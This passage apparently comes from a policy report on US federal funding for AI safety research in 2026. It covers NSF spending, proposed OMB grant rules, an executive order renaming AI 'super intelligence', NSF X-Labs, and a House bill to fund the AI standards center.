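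Funding from Congress may not be enough to secure an NSF safety programme. The NIH, under the same president, spent its entire budget of about $34 billion for outside research. Noam Ross, a co-founder of Grant Witness, told AIP that the difference between the two agencies shows how much depends on the restraints and directions Congress writes into its spending bills. If he is right, a safety programme would be much more secure if Congress named it in law and required the NSF to spend the money by a certain date. Awards from a programme that existed only because NSF staff chose to create it could easily have been among those never made.

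The administration's priorities could also help AI safety research. The AI Action Plan includes interpretability, control and robustness, so researchers in these areas have a case for receiving some of the money the NSF held back. Those who study discrimination by AI, or which uses of AI to forbid, probably do not. Researchers who depended on this support would also risk losing it if the next plan had different priorities.

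### Who would make the decisions

The White House budget office has proposed a rule that would let political appointees, rather than panels of independent scientists, decide which research gets federal money, according to Kovac, in *U.S. lawmakers push to put controversial OMB research grant rules on hold*. The public sent in about half a million comments by July 13, and several Nobel laureates were among the critics. In early August, congressional negotiators released a draft agreement to fund the government that would keep the existing system until at least December 11. Senator Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate's spending committee, had warned that the rule could politicise grants.

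Kratsios defended the change by citing a "real decline" in proposals for groundbreaking ideas, and said awards would still depend on merit. Boudreau's experiment on novel proposals partly supports him. That does not mean an appointee would do better than a panel, since the people who overruled panels at ARPA-E were technical specialists.

AI safety would be unusually exposed under such a rule, because officials within the same government disagree so much about it. One appointee might approve a control project at once because it appears in the AI Action Plan, while another might reject a similar project because its abstract mentions the risk of human extinction. Applicants would learn to relabel their work in whatever terms the current appointees liked.

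By November the NSF had dropped its plan to align its rules with the proposal, at least for the time being. That reduces the immediate danger, but the agency's leaders can change their minds, and a new doctoral student needs about five years of predictable rules.

### "Super intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Existing legal definitions of AI are unchanged for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). In early December, some agencies were still writing "AI", and people were still confused about what the new term meant (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion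 among federal agencies*).

The NSF has started to comply. It has replaced its web page on AI with *Super Intelligence*, which says that the agency has funded super intelligence research "since the early 1960s", but the button for finding such funding still searches for "artificial intelligence".

The meaning of "superintelligence" has broadened much as that of Drexler's word "nanotechnology" did, which is a closer parallel than anything in AI Forge. Safety researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than any person. The word, which Bostrom's 2014 book used as its title, distinguished the most extreme concerns from everyday problems with software. Federal documents now also use it for a program that recognises pedestrians.

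The meaning changed for different reasons in the two cases. Roco's broad definition of nanotechnology held together a coalition of scientists and helped them win money. The 2026 order brings no money, and probably few scientists asked for it. It also applies only to federal agencies, so researchers, companies and other governments can keep using the word in its old sense. The alignment field is unlikely to lose control of the word entirely, but it will have trouble using it in federal grant proposals. If an applicant proposed to study "the safety of superintelligence", a reviewer could not tell whether that meant a machine that might escape human control or a chatbot that gives incorrect tax advice.

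The NSF already uses the new term to describe research. In December it announced a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to build "super intelligence (SI)-native Molecular Microscopes", which will measure what is happening inside living cells (NSF). A year earlier, the microscopes would probably not have been given that label.

AI spending will also become harder to measure. Anyone who repeats the Federation of American Scientists' search of NSF awards for "artificial intelligence" could find that spending seems to collapse after September 2026, while a search for "super intelligence" would show a sharp rise, even though only the vocabulary had changed.

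AI Forge's third partner is the former AI Safety Institute. The forum's website now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and a bill in the House of Representatives would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

### New ways of funding and the powers of Congress

The NSF is also trying to improve how it gives out money. On October 8, 2026, it announced its Office of Metascience, which will test new methods of reviewing and funding research and publish the results (NSF). The agency plans to work on this with Britain's main research funding body. If the office compared several ways of choosing AI safety projects, it could supply evidence that nobody has now. When the NSF announced the office, it had not yet advertised for a director, and it did not say whether the office could require other parts of the agency to join its experiments.

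The first X-Labs selections followed in December. The NSF intends to fund seven teams in an opening phase, all working on scientific instruments for fields such as microscopy and neuroscience, the first of five topics for 2026 and 2027. An X-Lab might suit AI safety better than a professor's grant does. A team testing methods for detecting hidden goals, for example, would need engineers and a great deal of computing power for several years, and would not need to produce a thesis. So far, though, the awards are only planned, and no X-Lab has produced any research.

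Congress can do more than either of these experiments to make public funding dependable. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the standards center in law, with up to $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The center now exists only at the executive branch's discretion, and Congress gave it no more than $10 million for 2026. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the bill, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. Britain had promised its own institute an extra £120 million by October.

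A law would make the center harder to close, but it would not guarantee funding. An authorisation only sets a ceiling, and Congress has to provide the money in a separate spending bill each year. The NSF's experience in 2026 suggests that Congress may also need to make sure the agency spends the money.

The committee approved several other bills the same day. One, which passed by 29 votes to none, would make permanent a pilot scheme that gives researchers and students shared computing power and data. The bill could help university safety research as much as new grants would, because professors could study larger models without depending on a company or on DARPA. Another bill would require the NSF to support training for people who build trustworthy AI systems. None of the bills that Roll Call describes would create an NSF grant programme for AI safety research.
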